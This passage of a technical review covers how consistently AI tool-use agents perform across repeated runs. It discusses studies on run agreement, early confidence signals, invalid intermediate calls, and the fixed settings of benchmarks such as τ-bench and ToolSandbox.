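No model passed every run of a task while changing what it ordered. The study therefore documents agents that fail in different ways from run to run, and a stronger model might behave better. The study also found a fault in the test environment, MedAgentBench, which reports that a write has succeeded as long as its format is readable. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to the real record server at two addresses that the agents had used, the server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. Agents in the benchmark never receive that rejection, so they can't correct the mistake.

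Disagreement between runs can also be a warning sign. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models search documents to answer 200 questions, ten times each. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs of a question, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% when it used four or more. Question difficulty explains much of this gap. After Mehta controlled for it, the relationship remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

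A builder could have the agent answer only when three runs agree. With this rule, three of the four models were right on 87–88% of the questions they answered, up from 74–82% for a single run, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained about one percentage point in accuracy.

This filter misses errors that the agent makes every time. In 5.5–10% of questions, a model took nearly the same path in all its runs and reached the wrong answer. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors. The state-dependent agent is the extreme case, because its runs agree perfectly in the states where it fails. Mehta also notes that the statistics assume independent runs, and runs that share a database would not be independent. For a purge, the builder could have the agent propose the call three times and compare the proposals before executing any, since the first execution would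 already delete the data.

For longer tasks, *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed existing runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tool-use tasks that 22 models had each attempted three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% had mixed results. Three runs are too few to classify a pair with certainty. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 73% chance of failing all three, so some of the 65.0% probably belong with the mixed results. Each task also has only one starting state, so a model that always fails may lack either the ability to do the task or a fact that is hidden from it.

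Within the mixed pairs, Lee compared each run's tools with those that most successful runs of the task had used. Successful runs stayed closer to this set than failed ones, but the difference was not significant until three quarters of the way through. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the usual tools at the three-quarter point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate comes from past runs, and an actual restart would also have to undo any changes the run had already made.

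Yagubyan, by contrast, found that 60% of differences between runs began in the first two calls. Both results can be true, because runs may diverge early without changing the outcome. Yagubyan's tasks also took only a few calls, while Toolathlon's took about 20 turns.

Newer models are not much more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months, giving each model five attempts at every task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but the models' overall reliability scores improved only a little. Results varied even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. They measured the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The erratic agent would score 0.64 on this measure, and the state-dependent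 agent would score 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a builder has to consider accuracy as well.

Rabanser and colleagues also varied the environment by renaming parameters, changing date formats and injecting tool errors, and most models handled these changes well. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise adds perturbations and injected faults to pass^k. Renaming a field changes how the state looks to the agent but not the underlying facts, so good results on such tests don't show how an agent handles a different hidden setting.

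### Whether early doubt predicts failure

A builder could stop a failing run early if the agent's confidence dropped well before the failure. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using 646 research questions and five open models that each attempted every question eight times. The model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

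At the last step of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and combining the signals didn't help. At that point the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs eventually succeeded.

One reason is that agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times on average. Confidence halfway through a run often concerned an idea that the agent later dropped. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore recommend checking confidence at the end of the run and restarting if it is low. This gave better accuracy than interrupting the agent to reflect, for a similar number of steps.

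The advice suits research tasks, where a search changes nothing. Early confidence was more informative on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where commands create and modify files. Halfway through, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Agents also changed direction less often on these tasks, perhaps because their earlier commands had already altered the files. Other differences between coding and research tasks could also explain these results.

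When an agent can delete records, low confidence at the end of a run comes too late to prevent harm, but the builder can still use it to choose which runs to inspect. A run that ends with high confidence may also have caused harm, because a reply such as "purge completed" gives the agent no reason for doubt.

### Successful runs that contain invalid calls

Checking only a run's final state can miss errors made along the way. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks a run's calls in order. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, the preconditions hold in the current state, and every value it refers to is available. A "prefix", the first k calls of a run, is executable if all of its calls are. The method records where the first invalid call occurs and what share of runs have no invalid calls.

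The researchers tested three models with four agent designs on 564 tasks from BFCL, ToolSandbox and τ³-bench, a 2026 successor to τ-bench. The table shows three of the designs with GPT-5.4.

| Agent design | BFCL: task solved | BFCL: no invalid call | ToolSandbox: task solved | ToolSandbox: no invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts step by step without a plan | 61% | 69% | 59% | 74% |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 94% | 47% | 69% | 48% |
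| Follows a plan that a second model has checked | 94% | 94% | 63% | 94% |

On BFCL, the unchecked and checked plans look equally good if the tester scores only the outcome. The gap between tasks solved and tasks solved without an invalid call was largest for Llama-4 Maverick with an unchecked plan. It solved 148 of the 200 tasks, but made at least one invalid call in 138 (93%) of those it solved.

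An invalid call does little harm if the server rejects it and changes nothing. The agent loses a little time and may learn something, such as that a ticket needs a manager's approval. But if earlier calls have already sent emails or charged a card, a failure in the middle leaves the job half done. The measure also ignores valid calls that cause harm, such as purging the live database, so a tester still needs the log of side effects.

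Checking the plan didn't bring the same benefit on τ³-bench. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a customer's replies can make a plan outdated before the agent carries it out. They ran each task only once per model and design, so their results don't show whether an agent repeats the same invalid call from the same starting point.

### What the main benchmarks hold fixed

Many early tests of tool use relied on services that kept no state between calls. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) introduced tools that change a shared state and depend on it in ways the request doesn't mention. For example, an agent may have to turn on a network connection before it can send a message. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, and it scores intermediate steps and forbidden events as well as the end result. τ-bench (2024) compares the final database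 with the correct one.

In both benchmarks, only the agent can act on the environment. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) also gives the simulated user tools. In its telecom tasks, the agent has to guide a customer through technical support while the customer's actions change the shared state. The formal model is a decentralised POMDP, in which several parties act and each sees only part of the state. Models did significantly worse when they shared control with a user than when they worked alone. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the scoring requires the final database to match the expected one exactly.

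The latest scores come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and *Tau2 Retail*, which collect results for many models. They also come from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page for 20 November 2026 and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| τ²-bench retail | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| τ²-bench airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 |
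| τ³-bench banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max |

The telecom test is saturated and the retail test is nearly saturated, even though the leading models on them are no longer the newest. The airline score is harder to interpret. In the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. OpenRouter uses the airline test to compare the companies that serve a model, not to measure what the model can do.

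Banking tasks are still difficult. The agent has to find its instructions in 698 documents, and a task needs 18.6 of them on average. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a post from the company that makes these benchmarks, reports that GPT-5.2 had the best result at the launch in March 2026, completing 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt with a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. If the agent had the same 37.4% chance of completing every task, pass^4 would be 0.374⁴, or about 2%. The actual figure is about ten times higher, so the successes are concentrated in tasks that the agent solves repeatedly.

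That concentration may reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as their hidden state. To separate the two, a tester has to run the same request from different starting states, which pass^k on τ-bench doesn't do. Yao and colleagues state that the user's instructions and the database's behaviour are identical in every attempt at a task, and only the agent's and simulated user's wording varies. OpenRouter also holds the tasks, the policy and the customer set-up fixed. The agent can read the company's policy, and the original tools are deterministic functions with no customer-specific workflows behind them. A score of 99% on telecom therefore doesn't show that the agent would still succeed if an administrator had recently added a rule.

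Other benchmarks have the missing features. World of Workflows has hidden rules, ComplexMCP can generate new starting data from a random seed, ToolBench-X adds faulty tools, and ThinkingBox-Bench repeats each task 20 times. A builder with a resettable copy of a company's system could combine these features. The builder would keep one request fixed, draw about 150 configurations and sets of records, and run the agent at least twice from each.
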